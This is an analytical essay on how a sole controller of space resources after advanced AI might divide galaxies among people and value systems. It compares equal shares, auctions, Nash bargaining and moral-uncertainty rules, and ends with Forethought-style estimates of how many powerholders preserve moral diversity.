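The classic argument against planning is that no planner can know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the relevant facts never exist in one place. One person knows of a half-empty ship, another of an idle machine, and each person knows how much their own aims matter to them. Prices let people act on these facts without reporting them to anyone. If a source of tin dries up, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

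Hayek's argument against central planning is weaker when applied to dividing up galaxies than to running a steel industry. He thought economic problems arise only because things change, and a civilisation that has already invented nearly everything may change slowly. He also allowed that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same solution as the market. To do so, it would have to assign something like a price to every scarce resource, as a market does.

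Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI able to do all human cognitive work would remove much of the obstacle. It could record knowledge that people now carry in their heads, and it could process far more of it at once. In their model, a headquarters and several local managers run something like a chain of cafés. If only the managers can know what their neighbourhoods like, they should own their cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to find out. If AI can pass that knowledge on, headquarters may do better by owning and coordinating everything. With *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can keep track of *K* cafés, central ownership is more efficient whenever

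λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here λ is how many times more a manager's effort achieves when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the fraction of its uncoordinated value that the effort would keep if the manager worked without headquarters. With 100 cafés and an α of a half, λ has to be about 15 before central ownership is sure to do better if headquarters can keep track of only 10 cafés. If it can keep track of all 100, a λ of about 1.5 is enough.

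But the cafés all serve one business, whereas a controller would be trying to serve people who disagree about what is worth having. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that machines may never learn human preferences perfectly, because predictions are less accurate for unusual tastes. They describe how a headquarters system ran Mrs. Fields Cookies shops in the 1980s, dictating when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The system had to forecast how many customers would come in, but its designers could assume that those customers liked cookies.

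Goldstein and Salib take a more radical version of Hayek's argument from his later work. Some preferences may not exist until people face a real choice, so even a perfect mind-reader could not discover them beforehand. This is quite plausible for preferences about owning a galaxy, which nobody has experienced. A planner could respond by giving people trial allotments, or by running simulated markets in which AI delegates bargain for each value system.

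A simulated bargain still needs a starting point. How much a delegate can get depends on what it would have if the talks failed, so the controller would have to choose imaginary endowments much as it would choose real ones. It would also have to choose a date, since the same people might settle for much less now than once they were very rich, as Forethought points out. Superintelligence doesn't remove these choices. Another commenter on Guthmann's post similarly objected that the proposal treats economic distribution as a problem that more information could solve.

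Distance would force even a sole owner to delegate decisions, because signals take several minutes to travel to Mars and back and millions of years to reach other large galaxies. But the local decision-makers could all be AIs that share the owner's values and work for the owner.

### Why people might misreport their values

A planner who can't read minds has to ask people what they want, and they may lie. Suppose C decides to use the hybrid good to raise B's score to 50. B values the hybrid at 90 percent, so C should build about 56 units. If B pretends to value it at only 60 percent, C will build about 83, and B's real score will be 75. C loses fewer than three points from the lie. But in a division among a hundred value systems, everyone would have the same reason to lie, and the planner would have a hundred false reports to work from.

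Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the study of such problems, introduced the idea of *incentive compatibility*. A rule for turning people's reports into outcomes is incentive compatible if people do best by reporting truthfully.

Trade between owners has this problem too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), a guide to the work of that year's winners, gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher they trade at the midpoint. Erika does better by asking for slightly more than the piano is worth to her. She occasionally loses a sale that would have earned her almost nothing, but she gets a better price whenever they do trade. Peter has the same kind of reason to bid low.

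If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best trading rules lead to a sale only when Peter values the piano at least 0.25 more than Erika does. They miss about 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16 percent of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this limit in 1983 for cases where both people are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money.

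A controller could use subsidies to encourage honest bids. Suppose it charges Peter whatever Erika says the piano is worth to her, and pays Erika whatever Peter says it is worth to him. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so they may as well tell the truth, and every worthwhile trade goes ahead. If Erika says 0.4 and Peter says 0.6, Peter pays 0.4, Erika receives 0.6 and the controller makes up the difference. But they could also agree that Erika will say 0 and Peter will say 1, then split the controller's money. It would cost the controller less to have many buyers and sellers, because no single bid would then move the price much and people would have little reason to misstate their values.

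The outlook is worse if a rule must always be efficient and never reward lying, whatever people's preferences are. Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proved that when two people divide several goods, any such rule always leaves one of them with nothing. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy-proofness and Pareto-efficiency in quasi-linear exchange economies*, showed similarly that for any number of people, under two further technical conditions, the rule must make one person a dictator. C keeping everything meets both requirements. It is efficient, and nobody has a reason to lie because their answers don't affect what they get. A controller who wants to divide its resources more evenly has to accept some waste or some lying, or find out what people value without relying on their word.

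Very capable AI might be able to infer people's values from years of behaviour or, if the recipients were digital minds, inspect those minds directly. These impossibility results assume that people's preferences are private, so they would not apply to people whose minds were transparent. But transparency would help Erika and Peter as much as the planner, since they could ask an AI they both trusted to verify what the piano was worth to each of them.

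People could still change what they want, even if an AI inspected their values. If a planner gave more to people whose values take more resources to satisfy, someone could deliberately acquire such values, and the AI would correctly find that the person sincerely held them. Equal endowments avoid this problem because they don't depend on what anyone wants. Among the three equals, A went from 33.3 to 100 without telling C anything about its values.

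### Taxes and threats

A controller could do better than freely trading equals at funding moral public goods. The million galaxy owners would all gain by funding consensium together, but each is tempted to free-ride. Forethought expects social pressure to solve this only in communities of hundreds or thousands. It also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some kinds of one-round scheme, no voluntary version can guarantee that everyone contributes.

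A controller could tax the people it had endowed, or hold back some galaxies for consensium before distributing the rest. It would need little information to decide. With a million people, switching to consensium is worthwhile if they value it more than a millionth as much as self-sims. In the example they value it a thousandth as much, so everyone could understate their concern a hundredfold and the controller would still choose correctly.

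People who don't value consensium at all are a harder case, since exempting them would give everyone a reason to claim they don't value it either. The controller could also fund its own favourite cause and present it as one that everyone shares.

Threats are the other weakness of free trade that a controller might correct. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. An offer to trade can't leave him worse off, because he can turn it down.

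Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage. Suppose Bob thinks that a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good. If 1 percent of all resources went to carrying out threats that cause suffering and the other 99 percent went to happiness, he would judge the result slightly worse than an empty universe. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

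If one controller holds everything, nobody else has the resources to make threats on this scale. Dividing its holdings would give others the means to make them. Equals could try to outlaw threats by agreement, but anyone who expected to profit from making them would have no reason to sign. Forethought doubts that a legal system could reliably prevent threats while being both stable and acceptable to everyone. A sole controller, however, could impose a ban without anyone's agreement by making it a condition of every share it gives.

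The ban on extortion would be hard to enforce. When Paul gives up meat in return for Victoria's donations, it is a trade because he would otherwise have eaten the meat. If he had started eating meat only so that she would pay him to stop, it would be extortion. To tell the two apart, the controller has to know what Paul would have done if Victoria hadn't been there, and Paul has an incentive to misreport it.

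The controller would also have to monitor what recipients did in every galaxy and be able to stop them, which is most of what it would need to take back their shares. No one would be able to monitor and stop the controller in the same way, and it would remain free to threaten all the recipients.

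## Rules for dividing resources among people and value systems

A controller that wants to share resources still has to decide who starts with how much, whether it lets people trade or simulates the trades they would make. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules that could set these starting shares, mostly with other problems in mind.

To compare the rules, suppose there are 100 identical galaxies and 100 people. Eighty are homesteaders, who want flourishing, recognisably human societies and would be fully satisfied with a total of ten galaxies. Fifteen are hedonists, who want as much happiness as possible, and five are worshippers, who want as much worship as possible. The hedonists and worshippers have linear values, and neither group sees any value in the other's projects.

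### Equal shares

The simplest rule gives every living person an equal share of the resources. It requires only a list of who is alive, and nobody can gain by misreporting their values. The homesteaders receive 80 galaxies, the hedonists 15 and the worshippers 5. But the homesteaders can use only ten of theirs, and the other groups have nothing to offer for the remaining 70, so 70 percent of all the resources go unused unless the homesteaders give them away.

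A second rule gives each value system the same amount, however many people hold it. Each of the three groups then gets a third of the galaxies, and about 23 go unused. This rule would appeal to a controller who thinks popularity is poor evidence of truth and worries, as Forethought does, that only a tiny minority might hold the correct moral view. But someone has to draw up an official list of value systems. If the worshippers split into two sects and persuade the controller to list both, worship gets half of all galaxies instead of a third. The hedonists could then split into three schools. Since no two people have exactly the same values, this could continue until each person counted as a separate value system and the rule gave everyone an equal share.

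### Equal budgets and an auction

In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who want to divide it fairly. Each receives the same number of clamshells, useful only as money, and bids with them for everything on the island. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to change their bids.

Suppose each of the 100 people gets one token to bid for galaxies. The auction clears at two-ninths of a token per galaxy. The homesteaders buy their ten galaxies for just over two tokens and have nearly 78 left, which are now worthless. The hedonists' 15 tokens buy 67.5 galaxies, and the worshippers' five buy 22.5. Everyone starts with an equal budget, and every galaxy is used because the homesteaders are left with spare tokens instead of galaxies they don't want.

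Dworkin's test of fairness is that nobody would rather have someone else's bundle than their own. The economist Hal Varian had already defined a fair allocation in 1974 as one that is both efficient and free of envy in this sense. Equal budgets rule out envy because everyone faces the same prices, so a homesteader who preferred what a hedonist bought could have bought it instead.

The auction requires less knowledge than most planning, since people only have to bid, and in a large auction they have little reason to bid dishonestly. But the envy test covers only what each person receives, so the auction leaves out what people think of each other's purchases, like Victoria's concern about Paul's diet. If one holder fills a galaxy with suffering, a hedonist may not want that holder's bundle but still be horrified by what happens in it.

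It can also give people with modest wants too little if there are few of them. Suppose there are five homesteaders, who still want ten galaxies in total, and 95 people with linear values. The price rises to one token, so the homesteaders can afford only five galaxies, half of what they want. Dworkin would accept some outcomes like this, because he thought people should bear the cost of their own expensive tastes. A controller trying to recover gains from trade might not, since five more galaxies would double the homesteaders' satisfaction and reduce everyone else's share by only about 5 percent.

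### Bargaining from a fallback point

John Nash proposed a rule for bargains in 1950. Each party has a score for every possible deal and a fallback score for what happens if there is no deal. Nash's rule picks the deal that makes the product of everyone's gains as large as possible. With three parties, that means maximising

(*s*₁ − *d*₁)(*s*₂ − *d*₂)(*s*₃ − *d*₃),

where *s* is a party's score under the deal and *d* is its fallback. The rule doesn't require anyone to compare happiness with worship. Multiplying all of one party's scores by ten, fallback included, makes no difference to which deal comes out on top.

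The division depends heavily on the fallback, which is what happens if the groups reach no deal. Suppose each group sends one bargainer and is scored by the percentage it gets of what it wants. If nobody gets anything without a deal, the homesteaders get their ten galaxies and the other two groups get 45 each. Now suppose the fallback is a lottery for total control, with one ticket per person. Without a deal, the hedonists could then expect 15 galaxies and the worshippers five. The homesteaders still take their ten, which leaves 70 galaxies beyond what the other two groups could expect from the lottery. The hedonists and worshippers split these equally and finish with 50 and 40.

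The galaxies that each group puts to use under four of the rules are:

| Rule | Homesteaders | Hedonists | Worshippers | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 10 | 15 | 5 | 70 |
| Equal shares per value system | 10 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| Equal budgets and an auction | 10 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining, lottery fallback | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

The homesteaders are fully satisfied in every row, so the choice among these rules matters only to the 20 people with linear values. The worshippers get as few as five galaxies or as many as 40, depending on the rule.

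A controller could also give larger groups more weight by raising each party's gain to the power of its share of the population. With either of these fallbacks, the bargain then gives the hedonists 67.5 galaxies and the worshippers 22.5, as the auction does. But without a deal the controller would keep everything, which neither fallback reflects. If the controller is a hedonist, its fallback score is already 100, no deal can improve on that, and Nash's rule leaves the other groups with nothing. The rule gives a different result only if the controller bargains as though it had less power than it does.

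Philosophers face a milder form of the same difficulty when they study moral uncertainty, or what someone should do when unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is to let the theories bargain. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a version by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who suggest choosing whichever fallback leads to satisfactory results. A controller who followed this suggestion would choose the division first and the fallback afterwards.

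Nash's rule also gives a theory less if it is risk-averse. In Lloyd's example, a donor has 60 percent confidence in a theory that favours global health and 40 percent in one that favours future generations. If both theories are risk-neutral, a bargain with a lottery as the fallback can divide the money 60–40. Suppose instead that the first theory is risk-averse, so that its score rises with the square root of the money it gets. A guaranteed 36 percent then scores as well as the lottery on that theory, and the bargain gives it only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect how much it gets.

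The lottery has a worse problem, which Thomas Cederborg identified in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Some agents might sincerely want to produce whatever other people most hate. A lottery for total control gives these agents far too much bargaining power, because everyone else will concede a lot to keep them from possibly winning. Suppose one of the 80 homesteaders is replaced by someone who would fill all 100 galaxies with suffering, and the hedonists think a galaxy of suffering is 100 times as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good. This replacement lowers the hedonists' fallback from 15 to −85. They would now rather accept a deal that gave them no galaxies and let this person fill four-fifths of a galaxy with suffering than take their chances in the lottery.

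### Satisfying the modest views first

Some value systems need so little that a controller could satisfy them first. It would give each satiable view enough to be nearly satisfied, starting with the one that needs the least, and divide the rest by some other rule. In the main case, the homesteaders would get ten galaxies and the other two groups would share the other 90. Dividing those 90 by headcount gives the same result as the auction. But when the homesteaders are a small minority, they get all ten galaxies under this rule and only five in the auction.

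The controller has to know how much each view needs, and people would have strong reasons to mislead it. The worshippers could say that 40 galaxies of worship would satisfy them completely, which would move them to the front of the queue and get them 40 galaxies instead of 22.5. Limiting what any view can take at the first stage would reduce the damage. But if each view were limited to its followers' equal share, for example, the five homesteaders would be back down to five galaxies.

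### Shares by the controller's confidence

A controller unsure which moral view is right might divide resources among the views in proportion to its confidence in each. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

Maximising expected value, the usual way of dealing with uncertainty, seldom produces an even-handed split. Suppose that, according to each theory in Lloyd's example, a dollar to its favoured cause does five times as much good as a dollar to the other, and that the two theories' units of good are comparable. If *h* is the percentage of the money that goes to global health, the expected value is 260 + 0.8*h*. This is highest when *h* is 100, so all the money goes to the cause favoured by the theory with 60 percent of the donor's confidence.

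Lloyd's alternative treats each theory as an imaginary person who owns a share of the donor's resources and can trade with the others. In one of his cases, two theories with equal confidence have 50 units each. One kind of project is worth 10 points per unit to the first theory and −10 to the second, another kind is the reverse, and a third is worth 9 to both. If each theory funds its own favourite, both score zero. If they sign a contract to spend all 100 units on the third kind, both score 900. They can also trade across time, with each giving up influence over decisions it cares little about in return for more influence over those it cares about most.

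When several deals would benefit everyone, Lloyd tentatively proposes choosing among them by rank. A party's score for a deal is the fraction of efficient, mutually acceptable deals that the party likes no more than that one. The rule picks the deal with the highest minimum score. If three parties rank three deals differently, but one deal is everyone's first or second choice, that deal wins. The rule doesn't put a party at a disadvantage merely for being cautious, because nobody has to express preferences as expected scores.

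*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) replaces the owners with delegates. Each moral theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to compromise with a small minority, because every vote for an option the majority dislikes gives that option some chance of winning.

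To prevent an unlikely option from winning by chance, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should negotiate as if there will be a lottery, but that the option with the most votes should actually win. This works for imaginary delegates, who can't find out, but real recipients would soon notice that no lottery took place. A controller dividing a very large number of star systems could hold a real lottery for each one, and the overall division would still be close to proportional.

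Another weakness of the parliament is that delegates who decide each question separately can't give way on something they care little about in return for support on something they care about a lot. They may end up with a series of decisions that is worse, by every theory's standards, than some other series. Newberry and Ord point out that deciding everything at once would avoid this, but would be hopelessly complicated for a human. A controller with superintelligent advisers might be able to do it.

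Dividing resources by the controller's confidence in each value system requires no information about anyone else, which is also the rule's main weakness. If the controller is 60 percent confident in hedonism and 40 percent confident in worship, the 80 homesteaders get nothing, although only ten galaxies would satisfy them. A controller with no doubts gives everything to its own view. Other people can get more only by changing the controller's mind. The rule was designed to guide one uncertain person's actions and doesn't address what other people are owed.

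### Splitting, copying and those who cannot claim

Rules that count people or confidence are safe from the splitting problem. Newberry and Ord give the example of someone who has 10 percent confidence in egoism and 90 percent in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it. If this person follows the single most likely theory, egoism wins with 10 percent against 9 percent for each version of utilitarianism. In a parliament, utilitarianism has 90 of the 100 delegates however many parties they form. Nash's rule is vulnerable if each value system gets one bargainer. If everyone gets nothing when bargaining fails, the worshippers could raise their total from 45 galaxies to 60 by splitting into two sects, but weighting the bargainers by population removes this advantage.

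Dividing resources by headcount creates a different problem once people can be digital. Suppose one worshipper makes 100 digital copies of themselves, and each copy counts as a person. Worshippers are now 105 of 200 people, and their equal share rises from five galaxies to 52.5. If each copy also gets a token in the auction, the worshippers' purchases rise from 22.5 galaxies to almost 79. The hedonists would then have a strong reason to copy themselves too, and the group with the most computers would end up with the largest share.

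One solution is to give copies no extra votes. *After Alignment*, by Dearnaley and Herd, discusses an ethical system in which all the uploads (digital copies) of a human mind share one vote, while AIs and animals have none. Goldstein and Salib consider several ways to stop AI voters from overwhelming a democracy. The law could deny votes to AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, since their votes would duplicate that person's. It could also cap the total share of votes that AIs hold, limit how fast they reproduce, or require new AIs to have randomly varied political views. These rules could also apply to shares of galaxies.

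Forethought suggests that a coalition of countries jointly building AGI should give each country a fixed number of votes, weighted roughly by its population at the start. If votes changed with population instead, the country that grew fastest could seize power, either through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot child-rearers. Giving every country one vote would be hard to justify, because people in about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American.

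Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. If two countries begin with equal populations and half the votes each, and one grows tenfold while the other stays the same, each citizen of the larger country ends up with a tenth of the voting power of a citizen of the smaller one. The same would happen if the controller permanently divided the galaxies among everyone alive on a certain date. People born later would depend on what existing owners chose to give them. The controller could keep a reserve for them, but if it paid out a fixed amount for each new person, it would again reward whoever reproduced fastest. Giving each owner's descendants a fixed amount to share avoids this, but leaves people from large families poorer through no fault of their own.

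Animals can't bid in an auction or send a bargainer, and AIs trained not to ask for anything may not be able to either. Many proposals count only humans. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a very advanced AI should do what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and understood themselves perfectly. The AI would act on these wishes only as far as most of those humans would then agree. Under this proposal, animals would benefit only if the better-informed humans cared about them.

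People who care about animals could spend their own shares on protecting them. This treats concern for animals like any other value, so nobody has to agree in advance about how much a mollusc matters. But only those who care would give up resources. If five people in the small case cared about animals and everyone else mistreated animals, those five would have to buy protection for every animal in 100 galaxies. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues instead for extending Yudkowsky's proposal to include present and future sentient non-humans. In a division of galaxies, this might mean giving animals their own share and appointing a trustee to manage it. The controller would then have to decide which beings were sentient, how much each counted and who should be the trustee.

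### What holders may not do

Forethought lists as an open question whether people who own space resources should be free to create beings that suffer terribly. Neither an equal division nor an auction prevents this. In an auction, for example, someone who enjoys cruelty can buy a galaxy with the same tokens as anyone else.

The controller could leave the division of resources to bargaining, but it would still have to decide who starts with which rights. If owners have a right to be cruel, everyone else has to pay them to stop, and people who never wanted to hurt anyone have a reason to pretend that they do. Nobody has to pay if owners lack that right. Both arrangements could be efficient if bargaining were costless, but they differ in who has to give something up, so the controller has to make a moral choice between them.

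Even in a generous division, a ban on cruelty could restrict recipients a little or a lot, depending on how the controller defines cruelty. Suppose it forbids anyone to create beings whose lives contain more suffering than happiness. The three groups in the small case lose almost nothing, but a group that wanted to fill a galaxy with wild ecosystems might lose everything, since many wild animals die soon after birth. Other bans could restrict recipients much more. A religious controller might forbid blasphemy, and a hedonist might forbid leaving a galaxy empty when it could be full of happy minds. If the controller bans everything it finds abhorrent, recipients can do little except what it would have done itself.

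The controller could let the recipients vote on bans and require a large majority, so that its own opinion counted no more than anyone else's. With a threshold of nine-tenths, though, the homesteaders and hedonists could together outlaw worship if they came to dislike it. A narrower principle would forbid only acts that hurt someone who hasn't agreed to them. This would protect worship, blasphemy and empty galaxies, but it would forbid the wild ecosystems if animals count as someone.

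The limits will probably reintroduce some of the controller's values. This seems acceptable if the list of limits is short. Having no limits would also be a value judgement, and a bad one for people like Bob, who think suffering does far more harm than happiness does good. A ban on threats intrudes less than a ban on cruelty, because it restricts how people get resources rather than what they use them for. It frustrates the final aims only of people who value making threats as an end in itself.

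### Would equal ownership waste too much?

Goldstein and Salib object to owning space in common and to dividing it equally among everyone. When a resource belongs to everyone, each user has a reason to overuse it and little reason to improve it. When it is split into tiny pieces among many people, anyone who wants to use it has to negotiate with all of them, and each can hold out for a better price. Goldstein and Salib think that clear, individual, medium-sized holdings work best, even if whoever gets there first keeps them.

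This objection is stronger against some equal divisions than others. Under the AI 2040 proposal, each person would get a galaxy, so the pieces would not be tiny. Dividing the swarm of solar collectors around the sun could be a problem, since billions of owners might have to agree before anyone could rearrange it.

The objection is also hard to reconcile with Goldstein and Salib's expectation that AI will bring the world closer to Coase's ideal of costless bargaining. If bargaining were costless, equal ownership would be about as efficient as any other kind. The cost of dealing with many small owners would count against equal ownership only while bargaining remained expensive.

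But even if negotiation were easy, Erika and Peter would miss some worthwhile trades by haggling over the price, and free-riding could make an assurance contract fail. A project that needs many owners to agree could fail even with perfect communication. The objection therefore still applies to large joint projects, such as moral public goods, but is much weaker for people who just want to use their own galaxies.

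A controller can also make people equally wealthy without splitting up the property. It could give everyone the same budget and auction medium-sized blocks to groups, or hand out equal numbers of shares in companies that each own a block. Goldstein and Salib's preference for letting early arrivals keep what they find doesn't help in this scenario, because the controller arrived everywhere first.

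### The prospect of an ad hoc split

Some sceptics doubt that any principled rule would decide how resources are divided. They expect a few powerful people, some representing nations or companies, to negotiate a split that reflects their bargaining positions. It is hard to think of a major negotiation that gave everyone in the world equal weight. Even democracies often depart from equality. The US Senate, for example, gives every state two seats regardless of population. Forethought's proposal for weighted votes lends the sceptics some support, because it weights votes by population partly so that the United States would find the result easier to accept.

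Others reply that equal shares for everyone alive is the obvious rule for parties who distrust each other to agree on. With any more complicated rule, each party would have reason to argue for a version that favours itself, and the dispute could turn into a race or a war that left everyone worse off. Outsiders could also check a simple instruction to an AI more easily than a complicated one.

This reply works best when several parties are each strong enough to wreck a deal. A sole controller doesn't need to placate anyone outside, so the danger of a fight gives it no reason to choose equality. If the controller is one person, the split could be whatever that person likes. If it is a small group, its members would bargain among themselves, and people outside would depend on whether any member shared their values. The homesteaders might still do well, because one sympathetic member with a tenth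 of the galaxies could give them everything they want. The worshippers get at least five galaxies under each of the four rules in the table, but they could easily get none from a negotiation where nobody spoke for them.

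## How many recipients are needed, and how different they must be

A small group that divides the galaxies among its own members will probably leave out every uncommon value system, and one of those could be correct. Adding recipients makes this less likely. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026), the main attempt to estimate how many are enough, gives a range of about 10,000 to 1,000,000 *powerholders*, meaning people with real control over how some resources are used. The estimate assumes that any two powerholders differ about as much as two randomly chosen living people.

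It concerns value on the correct moral view, not gains by Ord's measure. The essay takes the correct view to be the one its author would endorse on reflection, and assumes that this view is linear.

### The chance of including someone with the right values

The essay's central model, credited to MacAskill, has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" are devoted to the correct values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" also have linear values, but want something incompatible, such as keeping space pristine or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers" have satiable values and care little about anything beyond a pleasant Milky Way.

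Everyone bids for space resources in an auction. Most bidders are easygoers, who push up the prices of nearby resources and leave distant galaxies cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal budgets, the future achieves a fraction *B*/(*R* + *B*) of its possible value, or nothing if there are no bodhisattvas. In the earlier case with 100 galaxies, the homesteaders are easygoers. If the 15 hedonists were right and the five worshippers wrong, the auction would achieve 75 percent of the possible value in the model.

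Now suppose that *N* powerholders come at random from a population where a share *p* are bodhisattvas and a share *q* are rivals. The chance that the draw includes neither type is (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*. If it includes at least one of them, the bodhisattvas' expected share is *p*/(*p* + *q*). The expected value of the future is therefore

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*).

If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, a single powerholder achieves 0.01 percent of the possible value on average. A hundred achieve about 1 percent, 10,000 achieve 43 percent and a million achieve 50 percent. At first, each extra person is another chance to find a bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough to include a few of both rare types, the next person is as likely to be a rival as a bodhisattva, so the average stops rising. Adding more people still makes the result more predictable.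 With 10,000 powerholders, the only person who cares about distant galaxies could easily be a rival, while with a million, the bodhisattvas will almost always get between 40 and 60 percent.

Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought guesses that 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of those start with the right intuitions. Multiplying these estimates implies that between one person in a million and one in four is a bodhisattva. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely and rivals are as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in powerholders adds roughly nine percentage points, until the gains stop at around a million powerholders.

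The model gives much less reason for hope if rivals are common. If they are 10 percent of people and bodhisattvas are still 1 in 10,000, the expected value can't rise above 0.1 percent, however many people hold power.

### Public goods, reflection and destroyers

Even when rivals are common, they might agree to fund a moral public good. As in the million-galaxy example, at least 1/*m* people must take part, where *m* is how much each values the shared good compared with their favourite use of resources. Forethought guesses that *m* lies between a millionth and 1, with each order of magnitude equally likely. A hundred powerholders would then be enough in a third of cases, 10,000 in two-thirds, and a million in all. Forethought doubts that *m* is often much smaller, partly because such a weak preference would be hard to distinguish from no preference.

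Adding people can also backfire by making narrower deals more attractive. Suppose ten people from ten different nations each value copies of themselves at 1, their own nation's glory at 0.8 and "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, at 0.11. If all ten fund hedonium, each scores 1.1, slightly more than the 1 they would get from making copies of themselves. Forethought suggests that with twenty people, two from each nation, everyone would switch to national glory. This seems to be a mistake, since glory would give each of them 1.6 and hedonium 2.2. But the effect does occur if all ten newcomers come from one of the original nations. The eleven compatriots can then score 8.8 each by funding national glory. The other nine can get only 0.99 each from hedonium, so they go back to making copies of themselves.

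Powerholders might also improve each other's values by arguing. A lone ruler may hear only from dependents who have little wish to disagree. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first 10 to 100 powerholders, or from having several groups with different ideologies instead of one. But the powerholders would have to spend time with each other, not just with flattering friends and AIs.

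A larger number of recipients might help find rare moral insights. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) summarises a draft paper in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances. Powerholders could champion such visions, using AI to develop the strongest versions and trying to persuade other powerholders. Forethought thinks this source of value keeps growing until there are about 10,000 powerholders.

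The main cost of adding people in these models is the risk of including a "destroyer". This could be someone who sets off vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached, or who threatens to do so to extort concessions. It could also be someone who starts a hugely wasteful race through space. If one destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero, and a share *d* of people are destroyers, the expected value becomes

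*p*/(*p* + *q*) × ((1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)^*N*).

With bodhisattvas and rivals still at 1 in 10,000 each, the results are:

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

The best number in the last column is about 27,000. Forethought's wild guess is that destroyers are somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. If that is right, adding powerholders helps only up to about 10,000 of them.

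It gives this risk less weight than the benefits, because one person probably couldn't destroy so much alone. Other powerholders would probably foresee the danger and demand verifiable commitments before letting a potential destroyer leave the solar system. A controller could demand the same of every recipient, so it would have less reason to limit the number of recipients than there would be to limit the number of powers in a world where they were independent.

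### How far to trust the range

The range of 10,000 to 1,000,000 depends heavily on guesses. Suppose a controller shared its galaxies with 8,000 random people, about one in every million alive. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people, the expected value would be about 40 percent, four-fifths of what any larger number of recipients could achieve. If they each make up one in a million, the expected value would be less than 1 percent.

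Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number is higher than its models suggest. The models leave out the unfairness of extreme concentration, the illegitimate ways people often gain such power, and the kinds of people who tend to end up with it. If the correct view has diminishing returns rather than linear ones, that would probably favour more diversity too.

In its note on world government, Forethought counts moral diversity in orders of magnitude. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people gains eight, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive gains about one. In the later essay's models, the step from one million to a hundred million adds almost nothing. But by Ord's measure, the step from hundreds of millions to everyone is very important because it adds most of humanity. A random draw of 10,000 people would include about a hundred who hold any given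 view shared by 1 percent of the population, so common views would do well. Someone outside the draw who just wanted a home of their own would still depend on a recipient choosing to provide one.

### Strangers, followers and copies

A controller choosing 10,000 recipients could hold a lottery, pick people it knows, or make 10,000 copies of one person. Suppose 1 percent of people have the starting intuitions a bodhisattva needs, and 1 percent of those also have the necessary commitment and way of reflecting. The lottery has a 63 percent chance of picking at least one bodhisattva.

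If the controller instead picks 10,000 followers who all share its starting intuitions but otherwise vary as much as anyone, the chance of including a bodhisattva falls to 1 percent. Most likely the shared intuitions are wrong and the circle contains no bodhisattvas, but if they are right, it contains about a hundred. The average is still one, as in the lottery. Adding more followers wouldn't raise the 1 percent chance, which is the same as for a random draw of 100 strangers. Ten thousand copies that never diverged would have the same chance as one stranger.

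Forethought regards this as a major limitation of its numbers, especially for small groups. People who seize power together, such as employees of one AI company, will probably be close-knit and have similar backgrounds. A controller that shared only with its inner circle would have the same problem.

Similarity also makes moral public goods harder to fund. If a million recipients all worship the same god, joining together multiplies their spending on worship just as much as their spending on consensium, so they have no reason to switch. Copies could be an extreme case. Forethought supposes that people would value an exact copy's self-sims, so a million copies might fund self-sims together instead of consensium.

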